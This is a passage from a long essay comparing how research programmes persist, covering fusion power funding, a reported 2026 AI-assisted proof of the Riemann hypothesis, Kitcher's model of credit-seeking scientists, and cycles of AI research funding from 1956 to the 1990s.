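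ITER, the tokamak that 33 countries are building in the south of France, is supposed to show that a plasma can give out ten times the power that heats it. It will not generate electricity. Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power* that it was originally expected to cost €5.9 billion and start in 2016. By 2016 the estimate for construction had reached about €20 billion. In October 2025 European auditors put the cost to Europe alone at €25.8 billion. In 2024 ITER's managers proposed starting research in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039.

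Assembly has recently gone better. Workers lowered the seventh of the reactor vessel's nine sections into place on 25 and 26 November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and the last two should follow by mid-2027.

### Who kept paying when electricity was cheap

Cheap oil reduced the need for fusion, though not as completely as missiles had removed the need for a nuclear-powered bomber. American politicians lost interest in fusion as a source of energy, and its budget fell. The research survived because some of its funders wanted it for reasons other than energy.

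Weapons designers were among them. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992 and needed another way to study how they behave. The government built NIF for that purpose, and Ma told Gizmodo that its designers wanted data for national security rather than efficient power. A laboratory with that job can miss a deadline for ignition and keep its budget, because its main customer, the weapons programme, does not need electricity. The connection continued in August 2026, when NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, agreed on a framework for working with Pacific Fusion, a private company that was starting to build a research campus in New Mexico (NNSA 2026).

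National laboratories and universities also had their own reasons to continue, because they had expensive machines, permanent staff and students to train. In the decade before the mid-1980s, the American magnetic fusion programme supported the education of almost all of the country's plasma physicists. Unlike Babbage's engine, which had depended on one draughtsman, fusion had institutions that preserved the skills of thousands of people, even in years when hardly anyone in government expected a power station.

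International agreements made it harder for governments to leave fusion projects. The United States withdrew from ITER in the late 1990s, when Congress stopped funding it after the estimated cost reached $10 billion, but rejoined a few years later. The treaty that has governed ITER since 2007 allows members other than the European host to withdraw after ten years, but they still owe their share of the construction cost. A member that leaves once the machine is running must also help pay to dismantle it. Members contribute mostly parts made by their own companies, so a government that left would also take orders away from its own industry. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes how Russia has kept its role in ITER despite the war in Ukraine and European sanctions.

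A treaty like this can keep a project going when its members would not choose to start it again. The nuclear aircraft had no similar agreement, and Kennedy could cancel it with one decision.

### Private money since 2015

Private companies changed fusion research after better magnets became available. For a tokamak of a given size, fusion power rises roughly with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives about sixteen times the power. Manufacturers had begun to produce a superconducting tape that works in much stronger fields than older materials. In 2015 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a design for a small, powerful tokamak that would use this tape.

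A year later the American government stopped funding MIT's own tokamak. The machine closed as a result, but part of the team continued towards the same goal with other backers. They founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems in 2018, with $50 million from the Italian oil company Eni. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that the company had raised $4 billion by August 2026. It is assembling SPARC, a tokamak that should reach a Q above 10, and plans to supply the grid from a first power station in Virginia in the early 2030s.

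The fusion industry raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, bringing its total to $14.24 billion. *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports these figures from a Fusion Industry Association survey of 56 companies. Five companies have agreements to sell power, or similar deals, with customers including Microsoft and Google. The association's chief executive told the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai, 2026) that there were only 23 fusion companies in 2021, and that private investment in the past year far exceeded what governments set aside for fusion research. The association also named the electricity demand of AI data centres as a new reason for investment.

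Of the companies surveyed, 71% expect a fusion plant to supply the grid by the 2030s. None of them has yet shown a Q above 1. A large enough reward can justify investing in a company that will probably fail, so investors' interest is only modest evidence that fusion power is near. Romero Talamás himself expects many of the companies to merge or disappear within ten years.

European officials are also planning for commercial plants. In December 2026 the European Commission published its first fusion strategy, which includes two test facilities for the early 2030s and rules and funding arrangements by 2034. Neither facility would generate electricity. World Nuclear News' *EU launches fusion energy strategy* (2026) reports that the Fusion Industry Association welcomed the strategy but warned that public investment must "enable commercial fusion, not compete with it". The companies now have an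 interest in how governments spend their fusion money, so politicians who cut it would disappoint one more group.

### Progress or institutional momentum?

Some criticism of fusion research has come from people who worked on it. Robert Bussard helped set up the American programme in the early 1970s. In a 1995 letter to Congress, which appears in *The Government's Fusion Energy Program In Historic Perspective*, he wrote that the Department of Energy had committed itself to giant tokamaks because they justified giant budgets. He called the result "a defense-of-budget program - not a fusion-achievement program" and proposed prizes for technical milestones instead. Bussard was developing a smaller rival design, so he stood to gain from the change.

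A sceptic writing for Harvard's Belfer Center argued that, after nearly seventy years of research worldwide, the best tokamak performance was still inadequate, and that the National Ignition Facility fell short of a practical power source by a much larger factor than tokamaks did.

Defenders of fusion can answer that momentum alone would not have produced the results. Outsiders can check triple products and Q, and both have risen a great deal since the 1950s. ZETA's supporters had to withdraw their claim within months because other physicists knew what evidence to look for. The laboratories also lacked the influence to protect their budgets, which fell repeatedly. NIF eventually passed a threshold that physicists had failed to reach for about seventy years.

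Bussard's complaint seems strongest for the years between about 1997 and 2015. Tokamaks set no new records, the American programme had become mainly a scientific one, and ITER kept spending money while its starting date slipped. Yet the laboratories he accused of defending their budgets also preserved the expertise that private companies needed to start so quickly. When the new superconducting tape became available, people at MIT already knew how to design a tokamak around it. Keeping the laboratories going wasted some money, but it also prevented the kind of gap that followed Babbage.

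Everyone agrees on what a fusion power station is, and physicists can calculate roughly how far a given plasma is from the conditions a station requires. AI researchers can measure improvement on many tasks, but they have no accepted way to convert those scores into a distance from AGI. After a century of failure, AGI's defenders would therefore find it harder than fusion's to show funders that the field was slowly getting closer.

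The new investors could give up on fusion sooner than its earlier funders. Companies told the Fusion Industry Association that they would need an average of about $2.7 billion each to reach commercial power, and two-thirds of them named funding as their main short-term problem. A weapons laboratory can continue fusion research for decades without a power station because it never needed one. Shareholders who expected to sell electricity in the 2030s have less reason to stay if there is still none to sell by 2040.

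## The Riemann hypothesis: persistence for credit rather than money

Mathematicians took 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, more than twice as long as physicists have so far spent on fusion power. Unlike fusion research, the work needed no expensive equipment such as a tokamak. Universities paid mathematicians to teach and do research, and those who wanted to work on the hypothesis could do so at almost no extra cost. The main reward for proving it was priority credit, the recognition that goes to whoever solves a problem first.

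The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. David Hilbert included it in his list of unsolved problems in 1900, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a solution. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

### What Riemann proposed

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, have no divisors except 1 and themselves. They become rarer among larger numbers, and an old formula estimates how many there are below any given number. For a million, the formula gives about 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. Mathematicians wanted to know how wrong the estimate could be.

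Riemann linked the size of this error to a function now called the zeta function. It starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, which Riemann extended to complex values of s. These values correspond to points on a plane, and the function equals zero at infinitely many of them. Some of the zeros are easy to locate, and the hypothesis is that all the others lie on a single straight line, as Science News' *Here’s why we care about attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis* illustrates. If they do, the estimate is always very good. For a million, it is off by at most about 550.

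Popular accounts often promised more than this, but the benefits were mostly for other mathematicians. Parabola (2024) called the links between the hypothesis and cryptography or quantum physics "somewhere between tenuous and non-existent", and pointed out that a proof would probably leave other famous questions about primes open.

### A famous problem that hardly anyone attacked

Riemann was the first to give up on a proof. He wrote in 1859 that he had put the search aside after a few brief attempts because he did not need a proof for his immediate purpose.

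Number theorists have made much the same choice this century. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote in Quanta Magazine (2021) that he had learned not to make the hypothesis a focus of his research, because progress was too hard. *Riemann Hypothesis*, a page of notes on the problem, quotes Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto as saying that nobody had proposed a strategy that was "even semi-plausible". *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, May 2026) described a problem with a million-dollar prize that almost nobody was trying to solve. "The basic status is: nothing is happening," Kontorovich told Howlett, and he did not expect that to change.

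Yet the subject never went dormant, unlike general-purpose computing after Babbage. Mathematicians found several kinds of work they could publish without proving the hypothesis.

Some mathematicians proved parts of the hypothesis. G. H. Hardy showed in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on Riemann's line, but infinitely many others could still lie off it. Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that a positive share of all the zeros lie on the line. Norman Levinson raised the proven share to a third in 1974, and Brian Conrey raised it to two-fifths in 1989. Other mathematicians put limits on the possible exceptions, and Quanta Magazine reported a "sensational" result of this kind in July 2024.

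Others calculated zeros, including Alan Turing, who used an early computer to check about a thousand in 1950. By 2021 computers had checked more than ten trillion, and all were on the line. These calculations could have disproved the hypothesis by finding one zero off the line, but they could not have proved it. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, described a project that checked the hypothesis up to a height of 10⁸ on the line in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. The project took over 240,000 hours of processor time. The post appeared on 13 November 2026, a week before Alpöge's proof, which covered every height.

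Mathematicians also looked for equivalent statements, which are true exactly when the hypothesis is true. Jeffrey Lagarias published one in 2002 that anybody with a calculator can test. Take a whole number n, and let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. Lagarias's statement is that the divisors of n never add up to more than H + eᴴ × ln H. For example, the divisors of 12 add up to 28, and the formula gives 28.32. Equivalent statements let specialists in other areas use their own methods on the problem.

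The easiest way to use the hypothesis was to assume it, and many papers proved results that would follow if it was true. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, puts the number of papers and books about its consequences in the hundreds. Each one probably made solving the problem more valuable, since a single proof would complete all of these results.

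### The people who tried, and the proof

A direct attempt on the hypothesis was safest for someone whose career could no longer suffer. Michael Atiyah, one of the most honoured mathematicians of his time, presented a proof in 2018, when he was 89, but other mathematicians did not accept it. Andrew Wiles had a permanent post at Princeton when he spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, another very old problem. He waited to start until 1986, when a colleague's result connected the theorem to his own specialism.

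At least one person was working seriously on the Riemann hypothesis while Kontorovich saw nothing happening. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages, without AI, and had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford made Masullo's work public within hours of the announcement, although Masullo himself said the manuscript was far from ready. The hurry suggests that being first still mattered a great deal.

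Anthropic also tried, asking Claude to attempt the hypothesis in August 2026. Claude failed, but improved the known lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic called this an unintended by-product of the request and did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof. An attempt like this uses computing time but does not put anyone's promotion at risk, so the usual career reason for avoiding the problem no longer applies.

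In Alpöge's account, the successful attempt began with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ended on 16 November with a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. He found a way to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. He wrote that after this, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used decades earlier on a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. His method relies on a kind of multiplicity that is hard to find among whole numbers. The new proof imitates it with long chains of "theta lifts", a tool from another part of number theory.

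The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct a day after its release. The proof was 17 million lines long, so nobody had read it all. Volunteers confirmed that it proved the right statement, dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several independently written programs checked the steps.

Few people had expected a proof so soon. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that AI might help to find one in 2050. A week before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was still 2035. Kontorovich's remark in May described the field fairly but was a poor predictor of how long the problem would remain unsolved.

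As with gold, outsiders supplied what was missing, here a powerful general-purpose AI. But the alchemists' work contributed almost nothing to nuclear physics, whereas Alpöge and Claude built on 167 years of continued work in number theory. If everyone had left the subject in 1900 because the hypothesis looked hopeless, Claude would have had far fewer results to combine.

### How credit spreads people across approaches

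The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists fight over who was first because recognition for original work is the main reward science offers them. Such disputes continue. In September 2026 the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had started working on a famous problem about fluids after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied this, Scientific American reported.

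In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) asked whether this kind of self-interest might help science. He imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. If they all choose the more promising method and it is wrong, they will never find the structure. If they instead care only about winning a prize, some will choose the less promising method because fewer rivals would be using it.

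Suppose there are 70 researchers. One approach has a 60% chance of success and the other has 10%, whether many or few people work on it. If an approach succeeds, everyone in that group has an equal chance of the prize. A researcher's chance of winning is then the group's chance divided by the number of people in it:

| People on the favourite | People on the long shot | Each person's chance on the favourite | Each person's chance on the long shot |
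|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 1 | 0.87% | 10% |
| 65 | 5 | 0.92% | 2% |
| 60 | 10 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 20 | 1.2% | 0.5% |

If only one person works on the long shot, others can improve their chances by joining, until 60 people are on the favourite and 10 are on the long shot. Each person then has a 1% chance of success. Moving to the long shot would lower that to 10%/11, or 0.91%, and moving to the favourite would lower it to 60%/61, or 0.98%. Kitcher's formula for the number on the favourite is N × p₁/(p₁ + p₂), where N is the number of researchers and p₁ and p₂ are the favourite's and the long shot's chances of success. Here that gives 70 × 0.6/0.7 = 60.

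The field benefits too. Kitcher assumed that the two approaches could not both succeed, so working on both raises the total chance of success from 60% to 70%. Researchers can work on the long shot without believing in it more than their colleagues do.

This works less well if an approach needs a minimum number of people. Suppose the long shot reaches its full 10% chance only with seven researchers, and smaller groups do much worse. Under one of Kitcher's formulas, a researcher who switched to it alone would have about a 0.55% chance of the prize, compared with 0.86% for staying on the favourite with the other 69, so nobody would switch first. Two who switched together would each have about 0.99%, and both would gain. Kitcher therefore saw some value in laboratory heads who can take their students with them when they change direction.

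Kitcher held the number of people working on a problem fixed, which he admitted was unreasonable. This assumption matters a lot for the Riemann hypothesis, because number theorists can always work on other problems instead. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a proof would earn as much credit as 1,000 good papers, and that a number theorist could otherwise write two good papers a year. If there was a 1% chance each year that somebody would find a proof, the expected credit would equal ten papers a year, enough to make the problem worthwhile for five people. At 0.1%, it would equal one paper a year, enough for one person working half-time. So a famous problem can keep a few people working on it even when it looks nearly hopeless, which is roughly what happened with the Riemann hypothesis.

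The prize money would hardly have changed this. At a 0.1% chance per year, a million-dollar prize has an expected value of $1,000 a year, before anybody shares it. Other private support was also modest. *Prime Obsession* (Derbyshire, 2003) describes how the businessman John Fry and the mathematician Gerald Alexanderson established the American Institute of Mathematics in 1994. The institute sponsored a conference on the hypothesis two years later.

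Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defended the custom of giving all the credit to whoever finishes first, however close the others were. Society usually gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, and he argued that this custom leads researchers to spread themselves efficiently among programmes.

The argument depends on credit being assigned as it is in the models. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that the models leave out the social side of deciding who gets credit, and that this affects their conclusions. Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, adds that rewarding only the first discoverer discourages people from repeating experiments to check the results. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where volunteers with computers could check even a 17-million-line proof in a day. In a field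 without such checks, people might get credit for progress even if they were no closer to the goal.

### Do scientists really gamble for recognition?

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analysed about 6.5 million abstracts in biomedical chemistry to find out how often scientists take risks. They counted two chemicals as linked if both appeared in the same article, and checked whether any earlier article had already linked them. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in published articles were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a chemical new to the literature. These shares barely changed, although the number of unexplored combinations grew much faster than the number of known ones.

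Riskier articles received more citations on average:

- 8.38 for an article with only known links
- 11.00 for one with a new link between known chemicals
- 12.90 for one with a new chemical

This comparison seems to favour risk, but it leaves out projects that never produce an article. If safe projects always led to publication, a project looking for a new link would have to succeed at least 76% of the time (8.38/11.00) to earn as many citations on average. For a new chemical, the figure is 65%. Foster and colleagues thought that risky projects probably succeed less often than that, so scientists who wanted only citations should avoid them.

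Some scientists take the risk anyway. Winners of 137 scientific prizes had published new chemicals and new links between chemicals more often than other authors, and the study concluded that hope of exceptional recognition was the most plausible explanation for the gamble. That may be right, but the evidence is indirect, because the researchers could not see failed projects and did not ask scientists about their motives. Prize winners may also have had more money and staff, which would make a failure easier to survive. Looking for a new link between two chemicals is also a small gamble compared with working on a problem that no one has solved in a century.

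Recognition can also put people off. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. These scientists had worked in 3,076 small research areas, which the paper compared with 31,142 similar areas whose eminent scientists were still alive.

After a star's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison areas, while papers by everyone else rose by about 9%. Within five years, this increase had made up for the loss. Among papers that later ranked in the top 1% for citations, the increase was about 38%. Most of the growth came from outsiders who studied the area's central topics but did not build on the star's work.

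Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that star scientists had used grants or journals to keep outsiders away. The prospect of challenging a leading figure seems to have been enough to deter them. After a star died, fewer newcomers entered fields where the star's close collaborators controlled funding or publication.

The typical area kept its goal and became more open to new approaches. That makes it much sturdier than Babbage's programme, which nobody was waiting to enter. It also suggests that an unproductive approach can last as long as a respected founder does. The study warns against applying its results to fields with very different team sizes, such as pure mathematics, so they are weak evidence about number theorists. AI research might resemble the life sciences more closely than mathematics does, but the percentages may not carry over.

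### Careers too short for the problem

Credit in the distant future does not help a researcher who needs a job next year. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) describes how pressure to publish often leads young researchers to choose small experiments that journals are likely to accept. A doctoral student has a few years to produce a thesis. If the chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis in that time were one in 10,000, it would not be a sensible topic, even though a proof would bring enormous fame.

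The length and terms of a grant also affect what people attempt. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two groups of accomplished American life scientists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). One group was funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gave scientists considerable freedom and tolerated early failure. The other had grants from the National Institutes of Health, with shorter review cycles and results promised in advance. The Hughes scientists published high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into new lines of research more often. Some of the difference may be because the institute chose its scientists carefully, although the study tried to allow for this.

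James Evans, who worked on the chemistry study, told UChicago Medicine that funders could support people rather than projects, which would let scientists mix safe work with risky work. He also suggested rewarding whole groups, as Bell Labs once did. A tenured mathematician already has something close to support for the person rather than the project. Kontorovich could publish on other questions and return to the hypothesis if somebody found a way to make progress on it.

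A failed attempt can also have some value. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yıldırım announced a major result about gaps between primes and soon had to withdraw it. Goldston later wrote of mathematicians that "we all have lots of experience with humiliation". Their ideas still became an important part of another celebrated theorem about primes. But a young researcher without a secure post may not stay employed long enough to benefit when others use ideas from their failed work.

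The desire for recognition can keep researchers working on a problem that is far from being solved if they can wait for the credit, or if they find a neglected approach with few competitors. It can also lead others to choose problems that bring credit before their next application is due. If many researchers do this, a field can drift away from its original goal without anybody deciding to drop it.

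AI may make being first to a proof less attractive. According to McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), Tao argued in a 2026 lecture that mathematicians should give less weight to proving something first and more to explaining and improving proofs. If machines usually find proofs first, a young mathematician has less reason to spend years trying to beat them.

Work on a mathematical problem can continue with only part-time attention from a few people with secure jobs. AI researchers faced many of the same career pressures, but they also needed computers and programmers, so recognition from colleagues could not have sustained their work on its own.

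## Human-level AI from 1956 to 2010: funding cuts and a quieter goal

The armed forces paid for most early American AI research. In his Communications of the ACM column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, the historian Thomas Haigh recounts that in the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) was said to outspend all the world's other funders of AI combined. MIT and Stanford received most of the money. The researchers had almost nothing to sell, so they depended on persuading a few sponsors that a great success was close.

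Sponsors withdrew funding several times between 1966 and the early 1990s. The field still had many more researchers in 1990 than in 1970, but fewer of them talked about building a machine as intelligent as a person.

### What the founders expected

In 1950, Alan Turing estimated that sixty people working for fifty years, or 3,000 person-years, could program a machine to think as well as a human. In 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks estimated in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”* that people had already put in at least a million person-years.

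Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original sources for Open Philanthropy. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who took part in the Dartmouth summer study, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation".

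Some of the best-known predictions were less extreme than they now sound. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs with rough physical surroundings. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is probably a better guide to opinion in the field. About 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50.

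By then researchers had programs that worked in very simple settings. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU could answer typed questions about blocks on an imaginary table and move them on request. It became famous for one long, impressive dialogue. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh and published in Communications of the ACM, reports that Winograd later admitted he had carefully scripted the dialogue and said the program was never reliable, even with blocks.

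John McCarthy's forecasts became much vaguer. According to a colleague, he founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1977 he said that AI would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and take between five and 500 years. Such a wide range was difficult to disprove, but it gave sponsors little help in planning a budget.

### Translation, robots and the Pentagon

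The first big cut was to machine translation. The American government had supported it since the mid-1950s, mainly to read Russian documents. A 1954 demonstration had impressed journalists when a computer translated 49 selected sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words. In 1964 the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation set up ALPAC, a committee of seven scientists chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to examine progress.

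ALPAC reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. It found no machine translation of general scientific text and expected none soon. The government had spent about $20 million on machine translation by then, and it ended nearly all its funding. ALPAC did recommend further research in linguistics and on tools to help human translators. Machine translation faced the same problem as the nuclear bomber, because its sponsors wanted readable Russian documents and human translators could supply them more cheaply.

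Britain was the next to cut funding. In 1972 the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, to review AI. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the council intended the review to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important AI laboratory.

Lighthill's 1973 report divided AI into three parts. He approved of two of them, practical automation and computer models of the brain. He thought the third, a "bridge" between them that included general-purpose robots, had failed, and he expected people to abandon it within 25 years.

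Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets larger. A chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a program that looks six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, must consider 30⁶, or about 729 million, lines of play. Looking eight moves ahead raises that to about 656 billion. Programs could cope in small, artificial settings, but he saw no general method that would work in the real world. The government then ended support for AI at nearly all British universities.

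McCarthy debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution in London. *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) quotes McCarthy's later account of an exchange that the BBC left out of its broadcast. McCarthy pointed out that physicists had studied turbulence in fluids for a hundred years without fully understanding it. Lighthill, who worked on fluids himself, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. McCarthy was "completely floored". According to McCarthy, Lighthill's colleagues went on studying turbulence and made considerable advances.

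In the United States, ARPA had funded a few well-connected groups without formal competition or any promise of specific results. Congress then passed laws in 1969 and 1973 that required the agency's projects to have a direct military purpose, partly because members worried during the Vietnam War about the Pentagon's power over universities. The agency, by then called DARPA, began to scrutinize AI research much more closely. For example, it wanted a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands, but Carnegie Mellon's program understood speech only if the words came in a particular order. DARPA cancelled a contract there worth $3 million a year.

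The roboticist Hans Moravec partly blamed his colleagues for the funding cuts. In his account, they promised DARPA too much, fell short, and then felt unable to promise less in the next proposal. Competition for grants can thus keep forecasts optimistic even after researchers have privately become more cautious.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

These cuts are the usual evidence for a first AI winter in the mid-1970s. Haigh disputes that there was a winter then, arguing in Communications of the ACM that the number of people interested in AI was growing quickly. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, or one in every eleven ACM members. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, compared with the ten who had planned to meet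 at Dartmouth.

Joining a society is easy, so these figures are a better measure of interest than of paid research. Still, they are hard to reconcile with a collapse. The cuts mostly affected a few famous laboratories, whose members later wrote many of the histories. Elsewhere, universities were setting up computer science departments and hiring people to teach AI.

Interest in human-level AI did not grow along with the field. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. One collection of forecasts contains only three by individuals from the years between 1971 and 1992. It may be missing some, but histories of the field also describe researchers becoming more careful. Muehlhauser knew of no survey on the question between 1972 and 2005. Interest in the goal had begun to fade while the number of researchers was still rising, so a shortage of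 money cannot be the whole explanation. Many researchers had learned how hard the problem was.

### Japan brings the money back

Researchers found they could sell expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist such as a doctor, turned the answers into rules, and tested the program on real cases to find its mistakes. The best-known commercial system, XCON, worked out the parts needed for each customer's computer at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its first version had 480 rules. DEC claimed annual savings of over $40 million from XCON and a companion program, according to Communications of the ACM.

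In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government plan to build intelligent computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, a pioneer of expert systems, told Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing unless their government spent heavily on the technology. His warning seemed plausible because Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in televisions and motorcycles. Many politicians also thought that leadership in computing would soon matter more than leadership in traditional manufacturing. Feigenbaum had an interest in the outcome, since he co-founded three AI companies.

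Governments responded quickly. Only ten years after Lighthill's report, Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme, which paid for AI and other computing. The European Community set up the ESPRIT programme, and American companies formed a research consortium. In 1983 DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars over ten years on AI, chips and faster computers. By 1985 it had 92 projects at 60 institutions. Private investment in expert systems was also about a billion dollars in 1985 alone, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026).

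The rivalry worked much as rumours of a Soviet nuclear bomber had in the 1950s. Politicians with no view on whether AI would succeed could still worry that another country would get there first. Unlike the bomber, Japan's project existed, but the Japanese had not solved the problems that Lighthill had described. The evidence on human-level AI had not changed enough between 1973 and 1983 to explain such a reversal.

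Most of the new money also went towards shorter-term goals. DARPA planned to combine vision, language and reasoning in a machine of roughly human ability, but won over Congress with military uses such as a self-driving vehicle. After comparing sources from the time, Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about useful, specialised programs.

At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which Strategic Computing failed, Japan gave up, every AI company closed and nobody could get a grant. In this scenario, "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after nuclear winter.

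### The second collapse

Customers, rather than a committee, ended the expert systems boom. Thousands of them each found that the programs were unreliable outside their narrow subjects, could not learn, and needed constant attention. Communications of the ACM gives the example of DEC, which by 1989 had 59 technical staff looking after expert systems that were supposed to reduce the need for experts. Few companies could afford that. According to Senator, diagnosis programs were of little help to doctors even when they worked, because diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job.

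The makers of specialised AI computers failed for a different reason. Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in a language called Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics sold expensive machines designed to run it. By 1987 ordinary workstations from Sun and others could run Lisp well enough for much less. The cheaper computers were good for AI research, but as customers switched to them, a market worth about half a billion dollars largely disappeared within a year.

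Much of the fall in government funding was due to one new official, Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987. He cut AI research severely because he thought the agency should back whichever technology was about to take off, and he thought AI was not. Budgets were also tighter, and some Strategic Computing projects had disappointed, including the self-driving vehicle, which DARPA gave up at the end of 1987. Strategic Computing formally continued until 1993, but DARPA moved its attention to very fast computers for numerical work.

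Japan's project ended in the early 1990s without reaching its original goals. American researchers then lost their best argument for more public money, since their rival had failed too.

Strategic Computing may still have paid for itself. In 1991 the American military used one of its programs to plan the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War. Menzies repeats DARPA's claim that AI planning tools saved more during the war than the agency had invested in AI over decades. But DARPA was judging its own work, and transport planning is much narrower than human-level intelligence. The savings also came too late to prevent the cuts of 1987.

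### Who stayed

The available figures show a field that shrank from a peak but did not come close to disappearing:

- **Members.** The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), founded in 1979, had about 13,000 members in 1990.
- **Conferences.** Combined attendance fell sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. Menzies found that attendance at AAAI's own conference had been stable since 1995, well below its peak.
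- **University posts.** Haigh found no evidence that established AI professors left for other subjects in large numbers. Grants became harder to get, which reduced the openings for graduate students and young researchers.
- **Teaching.** In 1968 the ACM's model curriculum treated AI as an advanced option. The 1991 version included nine hours of lectures on AI and robotics for every computer science student.
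- **Publications.** In South Korea, AI papers and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. References to AI in English-language books fell, and by 2010 were less than a third as common as at their peak.
- **Prizes.** AI researchers won no Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, between 1995 and 2010.

The fall in conference attendance probably exaggerates the loss of researchers. During the boom, AAAI's meetings resembled trade shows, so some of the people who stopped coming were salespeople and customers. The boom also left AAAI with savings. Buchanan (2005) recalls in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI* that the conferences brought in substantial income, which the society invested in stocks and bonds.

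University posts probably did most to keep the field going. A professor who lost a DARPA contract still had a salary and students to teach, and could work on something cheaper until the next boom. In this respect AI was more like number theory than the nuclear aircraft programme, whose engineers worked for contractors. Nils Nilsson, who had worked on robots at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) since the 1960s, said of the 1970s cuts in a 2015 interview that AI researchers "weren't disheartened at all" (Faggella, 2015, *AI is So Hot, We Forgot All About The ‘AI Winter’*). But Nilsson had stayed in the field, and someone who left might have remembered the cuts differently.

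### New names and nearer aims

McDermott's joke about changing names came true. According to Senator, researchers kept the term "AI" out of grant proposals and wrote about "decision support" or "optimization" instead. Companies kept automating decisions with rules but now sold this as "business logic". Database manufacturers added similar features to their products. At a conference on practical uses of AI, the share of papers with "expert" in their titles fell from 29% between 1989 and 1991 to 19% between 1992 and 1996.

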